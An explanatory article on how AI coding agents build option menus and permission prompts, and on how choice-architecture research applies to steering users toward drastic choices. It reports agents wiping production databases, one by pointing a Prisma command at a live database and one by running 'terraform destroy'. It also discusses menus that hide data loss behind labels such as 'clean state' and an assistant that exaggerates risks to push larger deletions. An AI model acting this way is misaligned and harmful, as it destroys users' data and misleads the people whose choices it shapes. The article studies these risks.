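# How AI assistants frame option menus and steer people toward drastic choices

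## What is an option menu, and how often do AI agents offer one?

AI assistants often reach a point in a task where they could proceed in several ways. They may then stop and offer the user an *option menu*, a short list of possible actions to choose from. It can appear as buttons, a numbered list in a terminal, or a paragraph of chat describing possible next steps. Software has long had menus, but programmers used to write them in advance for all users. An AI model writes its menu on the spot for one user and one problem, usually without anyone else reading it first.

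Many of these menus come from agents, a term with no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. These tools make a menu choice more consequential. If a chatbot suggests deleting a file, the user still has to delete it, whereas an agent with access to the file can delete it a second after the user clicks.

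### A database that no longer matches its history

A developer's database can fall out of step with its migration history. A database's schema defines which tables exist and what each column holds. Developers change the schema through small files called migrations, and the full set of migrations lets anyone rebuild the schema from scratch. Prisma's *Troubleshooting*, a guide to one tool that manages migrations, describes two ways the database and the files can stop matching. Someone may change the database by hand, without a migration, or may edit or lose a migration that the database has already applied. The second can easily happen when a developer switches between two branches of the code.

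The developer asks an agent to sort it out, and the agent offers to

- (a) write a repair migration that brings the history back into line with the database,
- (b) restore a backup, or
- (c) reset the database, which erases all data and rebuilds the structure from the migration files.

Prisma's guide recommends option (c), a reset, for several of these problems. Even its procedure for keeping manual changes, in which the developer reads the database's current structure back into the schema file and generates a new migration, includes a prompt to reset. But the guide is for development machines, where the data is often disposable and a script can restore it. Prisma warns in its list of known limitations that a reset drops and recreates the whole database, and the company intends the command for development only.

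A *drastic option* is an action with large effects that are hard or impossible to undo, such as wiping a database or ending a marriage. Resetting a database is drastic if it is a business's live database with no good backup, but not if it is a scratch copy full of test data. The command can be identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the words "reset the database" which one is on offer.

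A *disproportionate option* is a drastic option whose likely harm far exceeds what the problem calls for, given the milder options available. Wiping a server that an intruder controls is drastic but may be the right choice, because a piecemeal clean-up could leave the intruder inside. Erasing years of customer records to fix a mismatch is disproportionate when a repair migration would fix it. Restoring a backup is harder to judge because it loses whatever people entered after the backup ran, which might be an hour's work or a month's. Judging these options requires facts about the backup, the data and the chances of a repair, which the agent may not have looked up before it wrote the list.

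### Four forms of menu

An agent can present these courses of action to the developer in quite different ways. The most explicit is a multiple-choice question that lists the three options side by side.

An agent can also present a plan for approval. Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads and asks questions before it changes anything. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, analyses the request, asks about scope and builds a structured plan before writing code (GitHub, 2026). Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar mode, in which the agent can pause its research to present options. The finished plan, though, normally contains only one course of action. If it includes a reset, the reset may be step four of nine, and the repair migration that the agent decided against may not appear at all. The user can approve the plan, refuse it or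 ask for changes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A *permission prompt* lets the user approve or reject one action that the agent is about to take. The software's rules generally determine when the prompt appears, while the model supplies the action. In its "Auto" setting, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can edit files and run commands inside the working folder without asking, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Calls to outside tools marked "destructive" always require approval, but this helps only if the tool's maker has applied the mark.

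For the developer with the broken history, a permission prompt would show only the reset command, though the developer could still ask for a milder option. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, documentation for developers who build their own agents on Claude, describes several replies beyond yes and no. An application can let the user edit the command before it runs, approve all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse and propose something else. In Anthropic's example of a refusal, a user turns down a deletion and asks the agent to compress the files into an archive instead. The prompt does not list the archive, so the user has to think of it.

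The simplest form is a list in ordinary chat. The model lists options, such as repairing the migration, restoring a backup or resetting the database, then ends its reply and waits. No format limits the number of options or requires a description of each, and the surrounding software can't easily tell that the reply contains a menu. This form doesn't require an agent, so it is the one people see when they ask an assistant about a quarrel or a job. An agent can also use both buttons and plain text. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the documentation for an open-source agent that people can reach through messaging apps, says that a single question with a single choice appears as native buttons on Telegram, Discord and Slack. On those apps, prompts with several questions appear as plain text, and the user can reply by typing a number.

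### One question, step by step

Developers have specified the multiple-choice question more precisely than any other form. In Claude's agent toolkit, the model asks one by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion, much as it would call a tool that runs a command. The exchange then goes as follows.

1. The model writes the question, a header of at most 12 characters, and the options, each with a label and a description. It also sets whether the user may pick more than one.
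2. The toolkit hands all this to the application that a developer has built around the model, and the agent's work pauses.
3. The application displays the question, in a terminal, a web form or a phone dialog as its developer prefers.
4. The user picks an option or, where the application allows it, types something else.
5. The application returns the text of the question paired with the label of the chosen option, and the model carries on from there.

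In the database case, the question might read "How should I fix the schema mismatch?", with the labels "Repair migration", "Restore backup" and "Reset database". The model might describe the reset as "Rebuilds the structure from the migration files, clean state", which would be true but would not tell the user that the data would be deleted. The format has no field for whether an action can be undone, so it would not expose the omission. The application's developer is not well placed to catch it either, because Anthropic has developers present Claude's questions and return the selections, but they cannot add their own questions to the flow.

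Each call can carry one to four questions with two to four options each, limits that Anthropic still listed in November 2026. Other makers use nearly the same design. Rao's *Feat*, a January 2026 change to the open-source code of Codex, added a question tool to that agent, and Google's *Ask User Tool* documents one for Gemini CLI. The designs differ most in how they let the user answer outside the listed options.

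| Question tool | Questions per call | Options per question | Answering outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude's agent toolkit | 1–4 | 2–4 | The application's developer can add an "Other" choice with a text field |
| Rao, Codex (January 2026) | 1–3 | 2–3, or none for an open question | The model includes "Other" where it seeks a free-form answer |
| Google, Gemini CLI | 1–4 | 2–4 | The model can ask a free-text question instead |
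| OpenClaw | 1–3 | 2–4 | The software always adds "Other" |

An "Other" field lets a developer give an instruction that isn't on the menu, such as asking the agent to copy the data somewhere safe before discussing resets. Anthropic says applications with this field should send back the user's own words rather than the word "Other", so the model receives the actual instruction.

The makers of some of these tools also set the order of the options. Rao instructs the model to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the end of its label. OpenClaw gives its model the same instruction, and in its sample exchange the user's answer comes back as "Staging (Recommended)". This mark is a *recommended label*. It helps a user who knows little about migrations and wants to know which repair the agent favours. But the list isn't designed to be neutral. The model's preferred option comes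 first and carries a label, and both position and labels can sway what people pick.

Makers also tell the model when to ask a question. LangChain, which publishes software for building agents, reserves its question tool for real choices, such as one between several valid approaches, and tells the model to skip simple yes-or-no confirmations and proceed on its best judgment. It still lets the model ask users to confirm a plan. OpenClaw rules that out, along with any question about whether the agent may proceed. These rules spare users trivial interruptions, but they also favour one phrasing of a risky step over another. The model should not use the tool to ask "May I reset the database?", but it can ask "Which of these three fixes do you want?" and list the reset as the third.

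After the developer picks an option such as the reset, the agent still has to issue the command. In Claude's toolkit, that command can trigger a separate permission prompt unless an earlier rule already approved commands of that kind. If it does, the developer would answer twice, the second time to confirm what looks like their own decision.

A *default* is the option that takes effect, or is preselected, if the person does nothing. A *fallback* is what happens if the user accepts none of the options. If the developer does not answer, an application built on Claude's toolkit can wait indefinitely. Claude Code's question dialogs used to continue on their own, but since a July 2026 release from Anthropic they also wait, unless the user turns on a timeout. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that with the timeout on, the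 program adopts whichever option is selected when the time runs out. That option is a default, and Tsukuboshi advises leaving the timeout off for work that involves important decisions. OpenClaw waits 900 seconds unless the agent sets another limit, then reports that no answer came, and the agent continues on its best judgment. This fallback does not limit the agent to the options it listed, or to the mildest of them.

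### How often agents stop to ask

The best figures come from the February 2026 study in which Anthropic set out its definition of an agent. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent stopped, and examined why Claude had stopped. The most common reason was to present the user with a choice between proposed approaches, at 35%. Gathering diagnostic information or test results accounted for 21%, clarifying a vague request for 13%, and asking for missing credentials or access for 12%. Getting approval before an action accounted for 11%, about a third of the share for offering a choice.

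Claude classified its own pauses, reading each one in the context of its session, and then grouped similar reasons together. The researchers merged some closely related groups and tidied their names. They could not inspect the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy rules, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude might well have misclassified some requests for approval as choices between approaches, particularly when one of the approaches was "go ahead". The 35% figure is therefore reliable enough to show what is common, but not to support fine comparisons.

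The 35% is also a share of stops, not of sessions or working time. Stops are categorised by their reason rather than by the options offered, so a choice between two colour schemes counts the same as a choice between a repair migration and a reset. The 35% therefore doesn't measure how often a menu included a drastic option. The study does show that menus are most likely on complex tasks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Users presumably also find it hardest to judge the options on hard tasks.

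To study the actions themselves, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other companies use to build Claude into their products. Each call is a single action, such as running a command. Claude again rated them, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. But agents take many actions, and if each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made a hundred calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. The chance surely varies between agents, since some will never make an irreversible call and others, such as those that send email, make them routinely.

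Some irreversible actions are also not drastic. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but usually does no harm. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe that several of the riskiest groups of calls were security tests. Most important for menus, the 0.8% figure includes only actions that agents took. It leaves out a reset that an agent offered and the developer declined, because no destructive call was made, and it leaves out lists of options in ordinary chat, which involve no tool calls.

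These figures all come from Anthropic's measurements of its own models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls and the vast majority of the Claude Code sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. This mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The 11% for approvals has probably fallen as a result. There is less reason to expect a fall in the 35%, because an automated check on commands can't determine which approach a user prefers.

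### Three ways to lose a database

When an agent's work ends in a wiped database, at least three different things may have happened, but news reports tend to say only that the AI deleted everything.

An agent may act without asking. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes a case similar to the example above. A developer reported that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 was repairing a personal project's database schema on its own when it ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a schema. The command needs a disposable scratch database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to the live system, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The agent offered no menu, and one might not have helped, because the agent probably would not have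 described a comparison as a reset.

An agent may also announce an action and the user may let it pass. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised that it had begun to destroy the site's live systems, including a database with years of course data. The magazine traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to erase the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev was reading the agent's messages as it worked. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writing as alexeyondata, he recounts that the agent said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything a given configuration has created in the cloud, because this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the parts one by one. "That looked logical," he writes, and he did not stop it. He could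 have objected, but the agent had not offered him a choice of alternatives, and he believed that only the newly created resources would be deleted.

In the remaining situation, the user picks an action from a list and the agent carries it out. Well-documented cases in which an AI wrote the list are hard to find, perhaps because nobody thinks to report them as AI incidents when a person made the choice. The nearest parallel doesn't involve AI. *URGENT* (Bila, 2025), a plea for help on a Prisma forum, describes an attempt to add a migration that ran into warnings of schema drift. The tool suggested a reset and warned that all data would be lost. Bila went ahead by mistake on the production database and lost more than 180 research protocols, with no local backup. Programmers had written the suggestion as fixed text for every user of the tool, most of whom would have been working on a development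 copy.

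## How does the make-up of a list change what people pick?

A developer may be more or less likely to choose a database reset depending on whether it is at the top or bottom of a list, already ticked, or next to something worse. The way options are arranged, described and preselected is called *choice architecture*, and it affects what people choose. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about half a century, mostly with pensions, consumer goods and imaginary dilemmas. They have found many ways to shift people's choices, but they still disagree about how large most of these effects are.

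### Defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from an American company's pension plan. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared staff who joined before and after April 1998. Earlier recruits had to sign up for the 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. The company enrolled later recruits automatically, at 3% of pay in a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out. By mid-1999, 86% of people hired in the first year of automatic enrolment were taking part, against 49% of those hired the year before, who had had longer to sign up. Among new recruits, participation more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

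Many of the new savers also kept the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. They could have changed either one, and many gave up part of their employer's matching contribution by staying at 3%.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein reported an online experiment on organ donation in which 161 respondents imagined that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents there were not donors unless they said otherwise, and 42% agreed to donate. Another group read that residents were donors unless they said otherwise, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed to donate.

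How much a default changes people's choices depends on what they would have chosen without it. The 3-point gap between the donor default and no default therefore matters as much as the better-known 40-point gap between the two defaults. Most of these people were willing to donate when asked outright, so the donor default hardly changed their choices, while the non-donor default kept many of them from agreeing to donate.

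The effect of a default also depends on how much people care about the choice. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, quotes Johnson and Goldstein as saying that defaults "should have little or no effect" on strong preferences. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, similarly reports that how easily a nudge sways people depends on whether they already wanted the option. Someone who asks an agent to repair a database's migration history probably cares strongly about the data but has no preference about the method. If the description of the default hides the loss of data, that person has little reason to reject it.

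Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation across countries. The rates ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands where people had to opt in, and from 86% to nearly 100% in countries where they had to opt out. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent psychologists misread these figures as the share of people who are willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the rate includes everyone who never objected, including some who never thought about it. Presumed consent also doesn't translate directly into transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes it as one of many factors that determine how many organs hospitals obtain.

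The pension result also shrank over time. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine 401(k) plans and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Earlier work had put the figure at 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Employees often change jobs, and many withdraw their balances when they do. Those who had never enrolled also had years to catch up.

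When a reset is preselected, the command runs once the developer clicks or a timeout accepts the selected option, and the lost data can't be recovered later. The weak long-run results for pensions and transplants are therefore poor evidence that defaults matter little when the action is immediate and permanent.

### Position and wording

People are usually more likely to pick an option when it is listed first. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) used a natural experiment in Ohio, where the order of candidates' names rotated from one voting precinct to the next. Candidates won about 2.5 percentage points more of the vote on average where their names came first. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. Economists were about 30% more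 likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top, even though one might expect them to choose papers based on their interests.

People sometimes favor the last option instead. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was best. The pair on the far left got 12% of the choices and the pair on the far right got 40%. Almost all the shoppers denied that position could have influenced them. The difference may be that a busy person skimming an email stops early, while a shopper who handles every item finishes with the last one. A user reading a numbered list in a terminal is closer to the economist with the email. If the first option is labeled "recommended", the label also pushes the user toward it.

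Wording can reverse a choice even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. People tended to avoid risk when thinking about gains and to accept it when thinking about losses.

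An agent can influence a developer's choice in the same way without saying anything false. Suppose an old backup holds 200 of 600 customer records, and an untested recovery script has a one-in-three chance of restoring all 600 but will otherwise destroy them all. Saying that the backup "saves 200 records" favours the backup, while saying that it "loses 400 records" favours the script. Describing a reset as "clean state" without mentioning the deletion is different, because it withholds the most important fact. Tversky and Kahneman's students had all the relevant facts, so framing experiments like theirs probably understate the effect of an omission.

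### Decoys and middle options

An option can affect a choice even if nobody picks it. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had students choose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Each product was described by two attributes, and typically each was better than its rival on one of them. The researchers then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the products, the target, but not clearly worse than the rival. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but the target's share rose by about nine percentage points on average. This *attraction effect* contradicted an assumption of most theories of choice, that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

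A list of database fixes could contain a decoy by accident. Suppose an agent offers a repair that takes an hour and keeps the data, and a reset that takes a minute and erases it. The agent also offers to delete the whole server and build a new one, which takes twenty minutes and also erases the data. The rebuild is slower than the reset and no safer, but it is quicker than the repair. If the attraction effect carries over, including the rebuild makes the reset look better by comparison.

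Simonson (1989) found a related effect in *Choice Based on Reasons*. Students chose from sets of two or three products, and a product tended to gain share when adding a more extreme one made it the middle option. This *compromise effect* was stronger among students who expected to justify their choices to others, perhaps because a middle option is easy to defend.

In a follow-up by Simonson and Tversky, *Choice in Context* (1992), people who could choose between a Minolta camera at about $170 and a better one at $240 split evenly. Another group could also choose a $470 model, and 22% of them chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

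About a fifth of the people picked the $470 camera. It also made the $240 camera look moderate, so that camera's share rose seven points despite the extra competition. The cheapest camera lost more than half its share.

A drastic option can have the same two effects on a list of fixes. Some developers who see a reset may choose it. Others may reject it and restore last month's backup, which feels sensible by comparison, though a repair migration would have lost nothing. Both effects draw people away from the mildest fix. The comparison with cameras is imperfect because a more expensive camera has better features, while a reset may have no advantage at all. The compromise effect seems most likely when users take severity as a sign of thoroughness.

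Salespeople and fundraisers know a version of this trick in which the options come one at a time. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 17% agreed. The researchers first asked other students for two hours a week of unpaid counselling for at least two years. Everybody refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. This is called the *door-in-the-face* technique, after the refusal it is designed to provoke.

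The control group is the closest match to an option menu. These students heard about both the counselling and the zoo trip before the researchers asked whether they would do either, and 25% agreed to the trip. With 24 students in each group, the difference between 17% and 25% is two people, so hearing about an extreme request beside a moderate one had little effect, if any. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that people feel they should answer one concession with another.

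*Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original door-in-the-face study in Germany and found similar compliance rates. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that the technique had a small effect on whether people agreed to a request, but no reliable effect on whether they then did what they had promised.

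For assistants, this suggests that the order of proposals in a conversation may matter more than the contents of a single list. An agent that proposes a reset, is refused, and then suggests "at least" restoring the backup has repeated the sequence used in the zoo experiment, even if nobody intended it. People may feel less obliged to return a concession from software than from a person, but they also have less chance to back out, because the agent can act on a yes immediately.

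### The extreme option that a president chose

When people add an extreme option to a list for contrast, it can end up being chosen. In late December 2019, after a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor, officials offered President Donald Trump several responses, including strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on Iranian-backed militias. According to a New York Times report that Firstpost carried in January 2020, the Pentagon also listed the killing of Major General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander, "mainly to make other options seem reasonable". Trump at first rejected that option and chose strikes on a militia. A few days later, after watching television pictures of protesters storming the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose to have Soleimani killed, which stunned top Pentagon officials.

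The report relies heavily on unnamed officials. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some of the characterisations were false but did not say which. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, later gave an account that fits poorly with the idea that the strike was a throwaway option. In *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general*, on Middle East Transparent, he writes that soon after taking command in March 2019 he asked for a plan to strike Soleimani, and that his staff developed options for months. He preferred to hit supply targets at first, and sent his superiors a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani, but did not advise against it. In PBS News Hour's *Former CENTCOM head reflects on leading most active command* (2024), he called the strike his own recommendation.

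McKenzie also places Trump's order on the Sunday evening, before the embassy protests had developed, which conflicts with the other account. Both could still be right about the option, since a regional headquarters may have studied the strike seriously while someone in Washington put it on a slide for contrast. Leaving it off might not have changed anything, because Trump, who McKenzie says was already very interested in Soleimani, could have asked for the option himself.

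In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, former defence officials Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020) treat the episode as a warning about the common habit of offering "Goldilocks" lists, with one option too mild, one too extreme and one meant to look just right. They point out that the throwaway options typically get much less attention and planning than the preferred one. The method "presumes that the decision-makers are in on the gag", they write, but sometimes decision-makers don't realise that the other options aren't serious.

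An agent that adds a reset just to fill out a list has little reason to check the backup first, so a developer who picks the reset gets the option the agent examined least.

### What a listing implies

Trump's advisers seem to have expected him to understand that the extreme option was there to make the others look better. Someone who doesn't know that convention may reasonably take it as a real proposal. An *implied recommendation* is what a user infers about an option's merit because the assistant listed it.

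The best evidence for this kind of inference concerns defaults. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006), some participants imagined that they were setting an organ donation policy. Those who were willing to donate were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen, and inferred from it what the policymaker thought people ought to do. It was sensible to read the default as advice, since people do tend to set defaults that match their own views.

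Madrian and Shea found signs of the same inference outside the laboratory. When the company began enrolling new staff automatically, longer-serving employees also began to make different choices about joining and investing. Inertia can't explain this, because the new default didn't apply to them. A plausible explanation is that they took the company's choice for new staff as investment advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a review of default experiments, also found larger effects where people were likely to see the default as an endorsement.

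The inference depends on trust. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, cites work by Brown and Krishna showing that consumers see some defaults as recommendations and others as attempts at manipulation. A shopper may suspect a preselected warranty because the shop profits from it, but a developer has less reason to suspect that an agent would gain from a reset, and so less reason to discount the suggestion.

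Listing an option is a weaker signal than making it the default, but people do learn from what a list contains. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked German adults how much television they watched each day. When most of the answer choices were below two and a half hours, 16% reported watching more than that, compared with 38% when most were above it. People apparently assumed that the choices covered the normal range and placed themselves within it. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, estimated that such inferences accounted for about two-thirds of the context effects in their product experiments. They argue that people who choose the middle option are often inferring what suits someone like them.

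How much a user should infer from seeing an option listed depends on how selective the assistant is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 broken databases, 50 (5%) need a reset. Two assistants list the reset in 90% of the cases that need one. The selective assistant also lists it in 20% of the other cases, and the indiscriminate one in 60%. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability based on evidence, gives the following results.

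| | Selective assistant | Indiscriminate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a reset that is right | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Lists a reset that is wrong | 190 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
| Chance that a listed reset is right | 45 / 235 ≈ 19% | 45 / 615 ≈ 7% |
| Chance that an unlisted reset is right | 5 / 765 ≈ 0.7% | 5 / 385 ≈ 1.3% |

A mention from the selective assistant raises the user's estimate from 5% to about 19%, while a mention from the indiscriminate assistant raises it only to about 7%. The mention changes the estimate more when it comes from the assistant that makes it less often.

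Even so, four out of five resets on the selective assistant's lists are wrong. A user who treats a listing as a recommendation, meaning that the option is probably a good idea, will usually be mistaken. Users of the indiscriminate assistant have a different problem, because they can't tell from the screen which kind of assistant wrote the list. People are used to human experts, who seldom mention drastic options for minor problems. If users assume the indiscriminate assistant is selective too, they will estimate a 19% chance that the reset is right, when the chance is really 7%.

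The assistant can close that gap either by being more selective about what it lists or by telling the user how likely each option is to be right, so that the user doesn't have to infer it from the list. A sentence such as "a reset is almost never needed for this problem" would give the user more information than the list alone can.

### How large are the effects?

Researchers often call a change in choice architecture a *nudge* if it steers people predictably without removing options or changing financial incentives much. To compare studies that measure different things, they use Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

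Defaults seem to have a strong effect on what people pick. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found an average *d* of 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in studies where people made a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showing no significant effect and two showing a significant effect in the opposite direction. All of the comparisons were between an opt-in and an opt-out, so they measure the effect of switching the default from one answer to its opposite. Preselecting a reset in a menu that had no preselection is a smaller change. In the organ donation experiment, switching from opt-in to opt-out made a difference of 40 points, while going from no default to opt-out made a difference of 3 points.

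The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, but judged it to be moderate.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged the publication bias in nudging research to be severe. Their method fits many statistical models to the same studies. Some estimate how much more likely journals are to publish significant results, and others check whether small, imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects. The method gives the most weight to the models that predict the data best. Adjusting for the bias reduced the average effect size (*d*) from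 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that supply information, such as labels, the evidence pointed strongly to no average effect.

Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice. This category matters most for menus because it includes defaults and the range of options, under the classification Mertens and colleagues used. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

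Others doubt that an average of such different studies means anything. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up some of the most extreme results in the pool. The largest food effect, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when the staff served them bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study replied that it had involved no nudging. Simmons and his colleagues argue that defaults plainly have large effects, and that publication bias could even run in reverse here, since few researchers would bother to test something so obvious.

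Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a similar criticism from the data. It notes that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrected averages are near zero partly because the models assume a symmetrical bell curve with many unpublished negative effects. Its own analysis implies that about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

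The blog also reports that, in one corrected model, the positive effects alone still average 0.44. This figure mainly reflects how much the effects vary. The model implies roughly a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the positive half of such a curve averages about 0.4, while the negative half averages about −0.4. The figure therefore gives a government little reason to expect that a nudge will work. But the variation is a concern when an AI model writes an option menu without any plan to steer, because an arrangement that nobody thought about could push users hard in either direction.

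Publication bias affects government trials less because unsuccessful trials are also kept on record. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run and analysed 126 of them, with 23 million participants. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a comparable set of academic papers. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group, against 10,006 in the government trials, so a modest effect could reach statistical significance in an academic trial of that size only if chance had inflated it. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since many of the government ones were letters and emails.

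The 1.4-point figure doesn't apply to defaults. DellaVigna and Linos explain in their working paper that they left default changes out of the main comparison, and that institutional constraints largely prevented the nudge units from trying any. The figure is a fair guess at what milder changes, such as rewording a description, might do. No single developer would notice a shift that small, but across a million menus it would change 14,000 choices.

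Later work mostly supports the sceptics on nudges as a whole. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached the same conclusion for one field. Both analyses pool many kinds of intervention, so particular kinds may still work.

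Defaults have the strongest support of the effects that bear on option menus, though their size is hard to predict in a new setting. The disease problem has also been replicated. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran it with 36 groups of participants and found the same reversal at about half the original size. Being listed first gives candidates a modest advantage in real elections, where the stakes are higher than in a laboratory. The compromise effect is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from studies of consumer goods.

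The attraction effect is the most fragile. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually vanished when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. An agent's options are typically short written descriptions without scores or pictures, so it is hard to say whether adding a pointless server rebuild to the list would make a reset more tempting.

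## How much power does the writer of the list have?

Order, framing and decoys affect people because they don't weigh their options perfectly. But the writer of a list would have some power even over someone who weighed them perfectly, because nobody can pick an option they don't know about. Political economists have used a simple model of votes on public spending to work out how much power that is. People worried about advanced AI have argued over a related question since the early 2010s, when some proposed building AI systems that suggest actions but never carry them out.

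### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on matters such as school budgets. An official, the agenda setter, makes one proposal. Voters can approve it or take the fallback that the law prescribes, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. They can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because nobody else can put one on the ballot. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so he or she proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

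The same reasoning applies to someone who asks an assistant to free up disk space. Suppose the user ideally wants to delete 20 GB of files and loses one unit of value for each GB above or below that. Deleting nothing and deleting 40 GB both miss the ideal by 20 GB, so the user loses 20 units either way. If the assistant proposes a single amount, the user will therefore accept anything up to 40 GB, assuming they say yes to a tie. An assistant that favoured large deletions would propose 40 GB, and the user would be no better off than before.

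Now suppose the assistant wrongly warns that the computer is about to fail, so that doing nothing looks like a loss of 50. The user will then accept a deletion of up to 70 GB, which is 50 GB too much. The table shows the results when the assistant always pushes for the largest deletion the user will accept.

| What the user has to choose from | GB deleted | User's actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the assistant makes no proposal | 0 | 20 |
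| One proposal, with an accurate fallback | 40 | 20 |
| One proposal, with an exaggerated fallback | 70 | 50 |
| The 70 GB proposal and a 30 GB option | 30 | 10 |
| The 70 GB proposal and a 20 GB option | 20 | 0 |

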